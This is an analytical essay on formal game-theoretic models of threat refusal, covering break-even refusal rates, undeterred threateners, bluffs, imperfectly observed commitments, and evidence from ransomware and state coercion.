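# Refusing Threats: Formal Models of Threats Deterred and Threats Carried Out

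## What it means to refuse threats, and how the costs are counted

A threat is an announcement by one party, the threatener, that it will harm another, the target, unless the target meets a demand. Targets are often advised never to give in. Threatening someone who always refuses gains the threatener nothing, so a known refuser should receive fewer threats. But some threats are still made, and the threatener may carry them out. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has several models for comparing these two effects, and refusal is not the best policy in every model.

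Tobias Baumann's essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a small example that introduces most of the quantities involved. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it costs her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

The game has up to three moves. Alice threatens or keeps quiet. If she threatens, Bob concedes or refuses. If he refuses, Alice carries out the threat or lets it drop. Measured against what each of them had at the start, the outcomes are:

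| Outcome | Alice (threatener) | Bob (target) |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Bob concedes | +G = +$1,000 | −D = −$1,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice lets it drop | 0 | 0 |
| Bob refuses, Alice carries it out | −K = −$500 | −H = −$10,000 |

G is the threatener's gain from a concession, K is the threatener's cost of carrying out the threat, D is the target's cost of conceding, and H is the target's harm if the threat is carried out. G and D are equal here only because the target pays the threatener. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) describes a threatener who will spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. In that case K is $100, G is what Bob's absence is worth to the threatener, and D is what the market was worth to Bob, so G and D could be very different.

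### Three ratios

Baumann reduces the four numbers to three ratios. G/K is what the threatener gains from a concession divided by what it loses by carrying out the threat. It is 2 in the example, but it would be 0.2 if the button also destroyed $5,000 of Alice's own money, and threatening would then be a much worse gamble. G/K also determines the break-even refusal rate, above which a threatener expects to lose by threatening.

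The ratio D/(H − D) compares the cost of conceding with the further loss that the target suffers if it refuses and the threatener follows through. Here it is 1,000/9,000, or about 0.11. A demand for $10 would lower it to 0.001, and a demand for $9,000 would raise it to 9, since paying would then save Bob only $1,000. Let q be the probability that Alice presses the button after a refusal. Refusing costs Bob qH on average and conceding costs him D, so conceding is cheaper when q is above D/H, or equivalently when the odds q/(1 − q) are above D/(H − D). If Bob considers only this one encounter, he does better to pay when he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will press the button.

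H/K is the harm done per dollar the threatener spends, 20 in the example. If the button wiped out Alice's savings along with Bob's, the ratio would be 1, and Baumann thinks the threat would no longer be believable, though Baumann grants that nothing fundamental rules it out. H/K has the weakest basis of the three, since Alice's gamble depends on G, K and how likely Bob is to refuse, while Bob's depends on D, H and q. If H/K matters, it is presumably because it changes q.

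Baumann's rule of thumb is that extortion works well only when G/K is above 1, D/(H − D) is below 1 and H/K is above 1. The rule can mislead. In the threat game in Clifton (2020), *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a concession takes 5 from the target (D) and gives 5 to the threatener (G), while carrying out the threat takes 10 from the target (H) and 2 from the threatener (K). The ratios are 2.5, 1 and 5, so the second just fails the rule. But a target who is sure that the threat is real still does better to concede, losing 5 instead of 10.

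The ratios are more useful for seeing what a defence does. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, a companion essay, Bob also gets a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. That raises K to $2,500 and H to $11,000. G/K falls from 2 to 0.4 and H/K from 20 to 4.4, so Alice has far less reason to threaten. If she threatens and follows through anyway, Bob ends up $1,000 worse off than he would have been without the second button. Unconditional refusal, the policy of never conceding to a threat whatever its size or credibility, likewise reduces the incentive to threaten but leaves the target worse off if a threat is made and carried out anyway.

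### Credibility, commitment and what each side knows

Suppose Bob has refused. Alice can now pay $500 to ruin him or walk away for free, and ruining him will not get her the $1,000. If money is all she cares about, she walks away. Bob can predict this, so he refuses, and Alice never threatens him because she can predict his refusal. Game theorists call this a subgame perfect equilibrium, which means that each player's plan remains the best choice at every point the game could reach. As Clifton notes, rational agents analysed this way never carry out a one-off threat, so a model in which such threats are carried out has to add something to this analysis.

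Usually the addition is a source of credibility, meaning a reason for one party to believe the other will do what it says. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, starts from the same difficulty, that a threat is implausible because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, and gives four ways around it. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler actually was. For some threateners, following through is the best move. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, mentions the sadist, and the person who expects to make more threats later and wants people to believe them.

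Binding oneself and putting up forfeits are both forms of commitment. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible when others believe the party will follow through. Suppose Alice deposits $600 with a third party, who keeps it if Bob refuses and she doesn't press the button. If Bob refuses, pressing costs her $500 and not pressing costs her $600, so she will press.

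Bob can use the same device, but he needs a much bigger deposit. If he is sure a threat is real, he loses $1,000 by conceding and $10,000 by refusing, so only a forfeit above $9,000 would hold him to his refusal. The forfeit need not be money. A target can stake its reputation by announcing publicly that it will never pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the United States' public stance on ransom demands from terrorists as an example. If the forfeit is weak, the target will tend to concede when H is large, which is when a threatener has most reason to test the refusal policy.

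The outcome depends a good deal on who commits first and whether the other side sees it. In Clifton's game, the threatener can commit to following through and the target can commit to refusing. Two combinations of choices are stable, meaning neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. Either the threatener threatens and the target concedes, or the target refuses and the threatener makes no threat. If each side plays for the outcome it prefers, the threatener makes a threat, the target refuses, and the threatener carries it out. Better foresight does not obviously help. Baumann considers two agents that can read each other's source code and finds it equally plausible that the target's refusal deters the threat and that the threatener's commitment forces a concession.

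Often neither side knows that much. Under incomplete information, a party does not know the other's payoffs, type or policy. Bob may not know whether pressing the button costs Alice $500 or gives her pleasure. Alice may not know Bob's refusal rate, r, the probability that he refuses a threat he receives (unconditional refusal is r = 1). Bob cannot easily convince her of it, because a target that would pay also has reason to say that it won't. A refuser can therefore still receive threats from people who do not know or believe its policy. Other people would threaten it whatever its policy was, and their fraction among all potential threateners is the undeterred share, u.

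A threat can be carried out even when neither side chose badly. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes a strategy that is ex ante optimal, the best one given what the agent knew when choosing it, from one that is ex post optimal, the best one given how things turned out. Costly conflict leaves both sides worse off than some deal would have, but either side may still have been right to risk it, given private information and the need to commit before knowing what the other had committed to. Hammond and colleagues give the example of a state that refuses to negotiate with terrorists, which may sacrifice some lives while building a reputation that saves more later. One hostage's death or one year without incident is not enough to judge such a policy, because its value depends on how many threats the alternative would have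 drawn, which nobody observes directly.

### What counts as a threat

A policy of refusing all threats needs a way to recognise them. Warnings are fairly easy to distinguish from threats, because a threatener attaches a new penalty to the target's choice, while someone giving a warning reports a danger that already exists. Schiller's example of a warning is someone shouting that a rope bridge will break if you step on it.

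Hard bargaining is a more difficult case. *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes ordinary negotiation as a series of implicit threats to walk away. On that account, a threat is extortion only if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than in the default, the outcome with no threat. H is zero when a buyer walks out of a shop, because the seller is no worse off than before, but it is $10,000 when Alice presses her button. G, H, K and D are all differences from the default, so two people who disagree about the default will disagree about whether there is any extortion to refuse.

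They often disagree. When a company wants to cut wages, the union can take the firm's long record of decent pay as the default, and management can answer that in a declining industry the default is declining pay. A photographer who takes pictures of an adulterous couple and sells them back looks like a blackmailer. If the couple merely strayed into a picture of somebody else, the payment looks more like a fee for suppressing it, but then it matters why the photographer works in places where such couples tend to meet. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer accepts that several baselines are useful and lets the choice depend on what is at issue.

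Baumann suggests taking as the default whatever the threatener would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. This gives the right answer for Alice, who has no other reason to press the button. But it also makes a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency technically extortion, since a pure egoist would not have helped, and few of those who recommend refusing threats mean that one should defy such laws. The distinction matters in practice because giving in to extortion encourages more extortion, while accepting a trade encourages more trade. A refuser who mistakes trade for extortion will turn down hard but worthwhile deals, and none of G, K, D or H includes that loss.

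### Executed harm, total loss and the alternative to refusing

There are two sensible ways to count a target's losses under a policy. Executed harm is the expected harm from only the threats that are carried out. It suits someone who cares far more about hostages' lives than about ransom money. It also fits Baumann's reason for studying threats, which is that carrying them out could cause very large amounts of harm. Total loss adds the losses from concessions. It suits a firm that considers a dollar of ransom as bad as a dollar of damage.

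The cost of a concession can be hard to determine. A government that pays $1 million for a captured journalist loses more than $1 million if the payment strengthens the kidnappers and encourages other groups. Some analysts would include all of these losses in D. But a model that also counts each later threat would then count the same kidnappings twice, so in such a model D has to mean only the direct cost of conceding, and the later threats have to be counted separately.

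Whether refusal does better can also depend on the policy it is compared with. In an invented example, each threat, like Alice's, demands $1,000 and would do $10,000 of harm. A target that always concedes receives 15 threats and pays each time, for a total loss of $15,000 and no executed harm. A target that always refuses receives three threats, one of which is carried out, so its total loss and its executed harm are both $10,000. Refusal therefore has a lower total loss than constant concession but more executed harm. It can never have less executed harm than constant concession if threateners don't carry out threats against targets who pay, because a target that always concedes then suffers none.

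Few real targets concede to every threat, though. Suppose a third target, which also receives 15 threats, decides case by case. It pays 13 and refuses two that look like bluffs, but both are real. Its executed harm is $20,000 and its total loss is $33,000, so the unconditional refuser does better on both measures. If the two threats had been bluffs, the third target would have lost $13,000 with no executed harm, and which target did better would again depend on the measure.

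## A single threat against a target whose refusal rate is known

Suppose Alice knows Bob's refusal rate, r, and has bound herself to carry out any threat he refuses. The only thing left for her to decide is whether to threaten him. With probability 1 − r he pays and she gains G. With probability r he refuses and she loses K. Keeping quiet gets her nothing, so she threatens only if

(1 − r)G > rK.

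Solving for r gives the break-even refusal rate:

r* = G/(G + K).

For Alice this is 1,000/1,500, or 2/3. If Bob refuses half the time, she expects to make $250 by threatening him ($500 from the chance that he pays, less $250 from the chance that he doesn't). If he refuses 80% of the time, she expects to lose $200, so she doesn't threaten him.

The value of r* depends only on the ratio of G to K. When the two are equal, r* is 1/2. If the button costs Alice $5,000 to press, r* drops to 1/6, and if Bob has a button of his own that raises K to $2,500, r* is 2/7. Neither D nor H appears in the formula, so once Alice knows how often Bob refuses, how badly the threat would hurt him doesn't affect her decision.

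Making a threat can also have a cost, in preparation or reputation, which *Factors of extortion scenarios* leaves out for simplicity. If every threat costs Alice m, whatever Bob does, the break-even rate becomes (G − m)/(G + K). With m at $100, it falls from 0.67 to 0.60. An expected fine for extortion has the same effect, and if it exceeds G, it deters Alice from threatening even a target that always pays. Risk aversion also lowers the rate, though not by much when K is small. If Alice values money logarithmically, so that each further dollar matters less to her, her break-even rate without m is 0.65 instead of 0.67. With the $5,000 button, it is 0.12 instead of 0.17.

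Ellsberg (1960) described a threshold of this kind in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*. He considered a Soviet leadership choosing between waiting and launching a nuclear attack, where waiting is a gamble because the United States might attack first. He called the probability of an American attack at which the two options are equally good the "critical risk". It equals the gamble's best payoff minus the safe payoff, divided by the gamble's best payoff minus its worst. Alice's payoffs (1,000, 0 and −500) give a critical risk of 2/3. For Bob, refusing is the gamble and paying is the safe option, and the critical risk is D/H, the 10% at which he should start to pay.

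Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, used critical risk to explain why American pressure worked against the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis but failed against North Vietnam. North Vietnam's critical risk looked much higher than the Soviet Union's, because the demand concerned something it valued far more, and the risk it perceived looked much lower.

### Where the known refusal rate comes from

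The formula assumes that Alice learns Bob's refusal rate, r, before she moves, and much of the benefit of refusing depends on her knowing it. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* analyses a game with the same three moves, played by a challenger and a defender. In one version, the challenger prefers the status quo to conflict and conflict to backing down, while the defender would rather concede than fight. If both choose their best move at each point, the challenger makes the demand and the defender concedes. If the defender were already committed to resisting, the challenger would make no demand, because a demand would lead to conflict, which the challenger likes less than the status quo.

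Zagare reads the evidence as showing that unconditionally hard-line policies tend to fail, while conditional cooperation does better. One supporting study, by Huth in 1988, found that firm but flexible negotiating was associated with success in deterring attacks on allies. This evidence comes from disputes between states with a continuing relationship, where a hard line can also mean rejecting reasonable compromises, so it applies only loosely to one-off extortion. It does suggest that a refusal rate of 1 is harder to establish in practice than to assume in a model.

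In another version of Zagare's game, the challenger prefers conflict to the status quo, so it makes its demand even though the defender will resist, and deterrence always fails. In the notation used here, such a threatener has a negative K because carrying out the threat leaves it better off than never having made one. No refusal rate deters threateners like this, so they are one source of the undeterred share, u.

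### A population of threateners

Bob may face many potential threateners, and they won't all have Alice's payoffs. This example uses an invented population with a distribution chosen for convenience. A share u will threaten Bob whatever his policy is. The rest have break-even rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, so a refusal rate of 0.3 deters 30% of them. Half of these have a G larger than their K, and a tenth have a G more than nine times their K. Every threatener in the population can make one threat, knows r, carries out the threat if Bob refuses, and spares him if he pays.

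At refusal rate r, a fraction 1 − r of the deterrable threateners still find it worthwhile. The share of the whole population that threatens is therefore

u + (1 − u)(1 − r) = 1 − (1 − u)r.

Bob refuses a fraction r of these threats, and each refusal ends in harm. Executed threats per potential threatener come to

r[1 − (1 − u)r] = r − (1 − u)r².

Raising r reduces the number of threats but increases the fraction that end in harm. At low r the second effect is stronger, because Bob still receives nearly all the threats and now refuses more of them. The number of executed threats peaks at r = 1/(2(1 − u)) and then falls. If u is above one half, the peak would lie beyond r = 1, so the number keeps rising until r = 1.

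The table below gives the figures for u = 0.2. The last column uses Bob's payoffs of $10,000 for an executed threat and $1,000 for a concession.

| Refusal rate | Share who threaten | Executed threats per potential threatener | Bob's average total loss per potential threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | $1,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.092 | $1,748 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.200 | $2,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.300 | $3,300 |
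| 0.625 | 0.50 | 0.313 | $3,313 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.288 | $2,952 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.200 | $2,000 |

If Bob used to refuse half of all threats and now refuses every one, executed threats fall from 0.30 to 0.20. If he used to refuse only a tenth, the same change raises them from 0.092 to 0.20. He receives far fewer threats than before in both cases. Executed threats rise in the second case because very few were carried out when he gave in to nearly all of them, and the threateners who aren't deterred by his refusal now carry out more than that.

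The dividing line is easy to find. Full refusal leaves u executed threats per potential threatener. The old policy's figure minus the new one's is

r − (1 − u)r² − u = (1 − r)[(1 − u)r − u],

which is positive only when r is above u/(1 − u). For u = 0.2 the line is at 0.25. If only 5% of threateners are undeterred, it is at about 0.05, and nearly anyone who refuses at all would do better to refuse always. If a third are undeterred, it is at 0.5. At one half or more, no starting point makes full refusal an improvement.

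A partial increase in refusal can lead to more executed threats than either no increase or full refusal. A target that moves from a refusal rate of 0.25 to 0.625 increases its executed threats by more than half, from 0.20 to 0.313. If it kept raising its refusal rate, it would return to 0.20 only at full refusal. This is a problem for anyone who adopts a policy of refusal but follows it only some of the time.

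### Always conceding as the alternative

Since a target that always concedes suffers no executed threats here, refusal can beat it only on total loss. Under constant concession every potential threatener makes a threat, including those who would never risk a refusal, and each costs the target D. Under full refusal only the undeterred threaten, at a cost of uH per potential threatener. Refusal has the lower total loss only if

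u < D/H.

For Bob the limit is 10%. If u is 0.2, he loses $2,000 per potential threatener by always refusing and $1,000 by always paying. If u is 0.05, always refusing costs him only $500. The limit equals his critical risk because he faces the same choice with each potential threatener, between losing $1,000 for certain and losing $10,000 with probability u.

The total loss in this population, [1 − (1 − u)r][D + (H − D)r], is concave in r, so it is lowest at a refusal rate of either 0 or 1. At u = 0.2, Bob's total loss is lowest if he always concedes, but that doesn't make always conceding a realistic choice if he currently refuses some threats. Moving to full refusal would also lower his total loss from any rate above about 0.14, though by less than moving to full concession.

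All this assumes that undeterred threateners spare a target that pays, and some may not. *Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener who can promise neither to carry out the threat after a refusal nor to hold back after a payment. If the threatener would benefit from doing the harm, the threat's success depends on whether the threatener can repeat it after the victim pays. With a finite number of periods, Shavell and Spier find that the threatener does the harm and the victim pays nothing. The victim has no reason to pay, because the threatener will want to do the harm in the end anyway.

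If the whole undeterred share is like this, Bob loses D + uH per potential threatener if he pays everyone and uH if he refuses everyone. Refusing therefore gives him a smaller total loss for any u, and the executed harm is the same under both policies. So it matters a great deal why the undeterred threaten, because someone who wants money and loses nothing by doing the harm might keep a bargain, while someone who wants to do the harm has little reason to.

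### Bluffs

So far the threatener has carried out the threat after every refusal. Let q again be the probability that a threatener follows through after a refusal. The threatener's expected loss from a refusal is then qK, and the break-even refusal rate rises to G/(G + qK). If Alice follows through half the time, the rate is 0.8 instead of 0.67, and if she follows through one time in ten, it is about 0.95. If she never follows through, she loses nothing when the target refuses, so any chance of payment makes the threat worth trying.

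Bluffers are therefore among the last to give up as r rises. The cost of making a threat eventually deters them. If each threat costs $100, a pure bluffer demanding $1,000 stops once Bob refuses more than 90% of the time.

Bluffs seem to make refusal more attractive. If every refused threat had the same probability q of being carried out, always refusing would have an expected loss of uqH, which would be better than always conceding if u < D/(qH). With q at one half, Bob would do better to refuse as long as the undeterred share u was below 20%. With q below 10%, he would do better to refuse whatever u was.

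But q is unlikely to stay the same when Bob changes his policy. If making a threat takes any effort or money, a bluffer can only lose against a target that always refuses, so bluffers drop out. The threateners who remain include those who are happy to do the harm, and they have no reason to bluff. If they all follow through, the condition is again u < D/H, even if most of the threats Bob received while he was still giving in were bluffs. A target that estimates q from the few threats it has refused could badly underestimate the harm per threat after it starts refusing more often.

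All this assumes that threateners with a positive K can bind themselves. If none of them can, they extract nothing by threatening in Shavell and Spier's model, and Bob loses nothing by refusing them all. His decision is harder if he cannot tell whether Alice is bound.

### When the threatener chooses the demand and the harm

Alice's demand of $1,000 is oddly low. If she is certain to carry out her threat and Bob compares only the two outcomes, he should pay anything up to $10,000.

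Suppose first that Bob refuses a fixed fraction of threats, however much the threatener demands. With K at $500 and r at 0.9, Alice loses money on average if she demands $1,000 but profits on average from any demand above $4,500, so Bob's refusal rate deters small demands but not large ones. Her break-even refusal rate is highest when she demands everything Bob owns, at 10,000/10,500, or about 0.95. Bob can deter large demands too by always refusing, or by refusing larger demands more often, which is a form of graded refusal.

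Large demands also make refusal more attractive relative to always paying. If Alice knows that a target will always pay, the target should expect her to demand nearly as much as the threat would cost it, which brings D/H close to 1. If everyone demands $9,000 from Bob, constant concession costs him $9,000 per potential threatener, while full refusal with u at 0.2 still costs $2,000. The limit on u rises from 10% to 90%. This is probably the strongest reason in the model to prefer refusal over concession, at least for a target that cares about total loss.

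How far demands rise depends on how well threateners can judge what their victims would pay. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) examines a case where they can judge this well. A validator is a computer that helps run the Ethereum blockchain, and its owner puts up a cryptocurrency deposit. An attacker who has taken control of a validator can threaten to trigger "slashing", a penalty that destroys part of the deposit. The attacker can estimate the victim's maximum payment much more accurately than an ordinary ransomware gang, which is unlikely to have a good estimate and may ask for less to avoid a refusal. Forcing the penalty probably costs the attacker little, so K is small and the break-even rate is close to 1.

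In *Non-coercive extortion in game theory*, Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues (2025) let the extortioner choose the size of both the fee and the threatened act, which is a gift. The extortioner tells one player in a game to pay the fee and commits, if that player declines, to reward another player for making a move that hurts the first. Suppose a supplier earns $100 more by delivering to Bob's shop than by going elsewhere, and losing the delivery would cost Bob $5,000. The extortioner can threaten Bob with that loss by promising the supplier $101 to go elsewhere if Bob doesn't pay, so K is $101. With a fee of $4,000, the extortioner's break-even rate is about 0.98. K here depends on how much the supplier must be offered to go elsewhere, and is unrelated to the size of Bob's loss.

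The threatener also chooses how much harm to threaten. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* notes that greater harm gives the target more reason to pay but costs the threatener more to inflict. The essay leaves a formal account for later work, but the break-even formula supplies part of one. Suppose Alice still asks for $1,000 but can set her button to any level of harm, and inflicting it costs her one twentieth of that amount. At $10,000 of harm r* is 0.67, at $5,000 it is 0.80, and at $2,000 it is about 0.91. If Bob's refusal rate doesn't depend on the harm, she should choose the smallest harm that makes her demand worth paying, a little over $1,000. If he gives in more readily to frightening threats, she has a reason to choose more. Refusing at the same rate whatever the harm should therefore make the threats that do arrive smaller, in addition to deterring others.

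That benefit disappears if she can raise the demand and the harm together. Doubling both leaves r* unchanged and doubles her expected profit, so if a threat is worth making, she does best to demand the most Bob can pay and increase the harm in proportion. No combination of demand and harm is profitable against a target who always refuses, because she loses K every time.

Being able to divide a harm into smaller pieces can matter more than the harm's total size. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) models a blackmailer who cannot commit to carrying out a threat, and who would also be left worse off by doing so. The blackmailer gets nothing if it can inflict the harm only once, but may be able to extract a stream of payments if it can divide the harm without limit or take visible steps that each carry some risk of disaster.

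### Other mixes of threateners

The condition u < D/H does not depend on the even spread of break-even rates. Whatever the spread, everyone threatens a target that always pays, and only the undeterred threaten one that always refuses. The other condition, u/(1 − u), does depend on it. More generally, full refusal reduces executed threats whenever the current number per potential threatener is above u, and that number can vary a lot with the mix. These are the executed threats per potential threatener for four invented mixes, all with u at 0.2:

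| Break-even rates of the deterrable threateners | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.092 | 0.228 | 0.300 | 0.308 | 0.200 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 0.5 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.100 | 0.140 | 0.200 |
| Spread evenly from 0.5 to 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.476 | 0.200 |
| All at 2/3, like Alice's | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.500 | 0.140 | 0.200 |

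When threateners are easy to deter, as in the second row, full refusal produces more executed threats than any other policy. Refusing half the time already deters everyone who can be deterred, so refusing more often only increases the number of threats the rest carry out. When threateners are hard to deter, as in the third row, moderate refusal leads to many executed threats, and full refusal leads to fewer for anyone who now refuses more than 20% of threats. Cheap threats with large demands, like the one against Ethereum validators, are closer to the third row.

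The last row has a sharp drop just above 2/3. Moving to full refusal helps a target that refuses half the time but hurts one that refuses 70% of the time, since executed threats rise from 0.14 to 0.20. A refusal rate between 0 and 1 can also give the lowest total loss here. With u at 0.12 and Bob's payoffs, always paying costs him $1,000 per potential threatener and always refusing costs $1,200, while refusing slightly more than two thirds of the time costs about $840. To get that result, he has to know the threateners' break-even rate, and they have to know his refusal rate quite precisely. If they think he refuses 60% of the time when he actually refuses 70%, they will all threaten him.

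## When the threatener misreads the policy or one side fails to keep it

The refusal rate, r, has done two jobs so far. Threateners used it to decide whether to threaten Bob, and it also fixed how many of their threats he refused. In practice, what threateners believe about Bob sets the number of threats he receives, while what he actually does sets how many of them end in harm. Let b be the refusal rate they believe in. In the invented population of the last section, with break-even rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, executed threats per potential threatener become

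r[1 − (1 − u)b].

Suppose that u is 0.2 and that Bob, as everyone knows, refuses half of all threats. Executed threats stand at 0.30. Then he switches to full refusal and nobody hears about it. He receives as many threats as before, 0.60 per potential threatener, but now refuses all of them, so executed threats double. If everyone hears, they fall to 0.20. If a fraction v hears and the rest still think he refuses half, executed threats are

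0.6v₀ + 0.2v = 0.6 − 0.4v, where v₀ = 1 − v.

The switch therefore reduces executed threats only if v is above 0.75. The threshold for reducing total loss is slightly lower, about 0.68, because Bob also stops paying.

In general, v has to exceed 1/(1 − u) minus Bob's old refusal rate. If he used to refuse 80% of threats, he gains as long as more than 45% of potential threateners hear of the policy. If he used to refuse 25%, he only breaks even when all of them hear of it.

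Switching to refusal is hardest for a target that has always paid. Everyone threatens such a target, so anyone who misses the news still threatens, as an undeterred threatener would. With u at only 0.05, full refusal would halve Bob's total loss, from $1,000 to $500 per potential threatener, if everyone knew. But about 95% of them must know for him to lose less than he did by paying. Even if every threatener could be deterred, 90% would have to know. So a target should want the news to spread well before it refuses its first threat.

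### Whether a small error undoes the policy

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side observes the move with even slight noise. To see why, suppose 5% of potential threateners are undeterred and the rest have Alice's payoffs. Bob chooses a policy, and each threatener gets a report of it that is right 99% of the time.

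Suppose Alice is certain that Bob has chosen to refuse. If she gets a report that he pays, she assumes it is one of the 1% of errors and still doesn't threaten him. Bob can then pay without attracting any extra threats, which costs him $50 per potential threatener instead of $500. So he would pay, and since Alice can work this out, she can't be certain that he refuses. If both sides have to make definite choices, the only stable outcome is that everyone threatens and Bob always pays, at a cost of $1,000.

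Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's result depends on ruling out random choices. If Bob adopts refusal with a probability of about 99.5%, Alice will still think there is a 2/3 chance that he refuses after a report that he pays. This is exactly her break-even rate, so she is willing to threaten after only some of these reports. If she threatens after slightly more than half of them, Bob has no reason to change his own odds. His loss is about $551, close to the $500 he would lose if everyone saw his policy perfectly. Van Damme and Hurkens show that Bagwell's game always has a solution like this when the noise is small, so a few wrong reports need not ruin a refusal policy.

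It may be a more serious problem if the threatener has to pay to learn the policy. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) found that in many standard games, if the second mover faces even a small cost to see the first move, the payoffs are the same as if it could not see the move. A gang that sends the same ransomware to thousands of firms presumably doesn't look up each firm's policy on ransoms. A firm with an unusually strict policy would then get little protection from it.

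### A refuser that sometimes yields

Now suppose that threateners read Bob correctly but he doesn't always do what he has committed to. He means to refuse every threat and yields with probability s. Alice expects to gain sG from his lapses and to lose (1 − s)K otherwise, so his policy deters her only if

s < K/(G + K).

The break-even refusal rate implies that Bob can yield to Alice up to a third of the time without giving her a reason to threaten him. If the prize were worth 19 times what Alice would lose by carrying out the threat, he could yield only 5% of the time.

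In the population with u at 0.2, a slip rate of 10% raises executed threats from 0.20 to 0.25. Bob yields to a tenth of the threats he receives, but he receives 40% more of them. His total loss rises from $2,000 to about $2,550 per potential threatener. Slips reduce executed threats if more than half of all threateners are undeterred, because then there is little deterrence to lose. Executed threats also fall, to 0.18 in this example, if nobody finds out about the slips. A refuser therefore has good reason to hide its slips, which makes a clean public record weaker evidence of consistent refusal than it looks.

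An average slip rate can also mislead, because the threatener picks the threat. Bob might hold firm against nearly all small threats but yield half the time when he stands to lose everything. His average slip rate could be 5%, but Alice, whose button would ruin him, faces a rate of 50% and will threaten him.

### A threatener that harms a target that has paid

Threateners can also fail to do as they said, by inflicting the harm after the target has paid. Let d be the probability of that. A target that always concedes receives a threat from everyone and suffers d executed threats per potential threatener. One that always refuses, and is known to, suffers u. Refusal therefore produces less executed harm if

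u < d.

So far d, the chance of harm after payment, has been zero, so constant concession always had the least executed harm. Judged by total loss, refusal is now preferable when u < D/H + d. For Bob, a 10% chance of harm after payment raises the limit on u from 10% to 20%.

Some of the best evidence on d comes from data theft, where criminals threaten to publish what they have stolen. According to figures from the insurer Resilience in Infosecurity Magazine's *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware Claims*, 30–40% of stolen data eventually leaks even if the victim pays, compared with 40–50% if the victim refuses. Taking the middle of each range, d is 0.35 and payment lowers the chance of a leak by only ten percentage points. Full refusal then results in less executed harm than full concession whenever u is below 0.35, even if every undeterred threatener follows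 through. If a target with u at 0.2 had always paid, more than about 81% of potential threateners would still need to know it had stopped for refusal to result in less executed harm than paying.

For a single victim, paying makes sense only if D is below (q − d)H, where q is again the probability of harm after a refusal. If q exceeds d by ten percentage points, the ransom would have to be less than a tenth of the damage from a leak. A threatener that victims can't trust can therefore demand much less. The size of the gap is uncertain because firms chose whether to pay. Those that paid may have had more damaging data or dealt with different gangs.

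Estimates for ransomware in general vary a good deal. Joe Hoosech, an incident responder interviewed for IT Brew's *What happens after a company pays a ransom?*, thinks that 75–80% of organisations that pay get their data decrypted and see no leak, which would put d at 20–25%. IT Brew's *Paying a ransom doesn't stop cybercriminals* describes a survey of 953 security professionals by the security company Proofpoint, in which only 56% of companies that paid one ransom regained access to their data, and 37% faced a second demand. SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026) gives a lower British figure for further extortion attempts, 22% of payers.

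These numbers don't all measure d. A second demand makes conceding more expensive, so it belongs in D unless the criminals also carry out the harm. When decryption fails, the cause is often faulty software or databases that the attack corrupted, rather than bad faith. The cause makes no difference to a victim deciding whether to pay, but it affects whether criminals who want to keep their word can do so.

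*Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a criminal who attacks a new victim each period and bears a small cost for restoring the files. If victims' expectations don't depend on the criminal's record, the criminal never restores files. If a single failure means that no victim ever pays again, restoring files is worthwhile even for a very impatient criminal. In the paper's numerical example, the criminal only has to value a dollar in the next period at more than two cents today.

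Between these extremes, the criminal's best policy depends on how victims learn. If victims look only at the most recent case in which someone paid, a sufficiently patient criminal always restores the files. The criminal can cheat some victims without much damage to its reputation if they judge by a large number of past cases. It also has less reason to be honest if victims confuse it with other gangs. A reputation for honesty is harder to establish in data theft, because a victim can test a decryption key but can't check that a criminal has deleted its copy of the data. According to SC Media, the police operation against the LockBit gang found that criminals often keep the data of victims who have paid.

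States that make threats have the same difficulty. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, argue that a threat works only if the target believes it will be punished if it resists and spared if it complies. Greater power makes a state's threat of punishment more believable but its promise of restraint less believable, because a powerful state can easily make another demand. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) describes a closely related "assurance dilemma," in which steps that make a threat more credible undermine the promise to spare a target that complies.

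Cebul and colleagues tested their argument on 1,028 Americans, who read about an imagined crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its sovereignty over disputed islands. Some read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others read that it had pressed Vietnam for more. A record of restraint made respondents about 13% less willing to resist. Chinese military superiority made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, but the first effect was about twice as large, so superiority also reduced resistance overall. The respondents were members of the public answering a hypothetical question, and a government in a real crisis may respond differently, so the direction of these effects is probably more reliable than their size.

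### Making refusal believable

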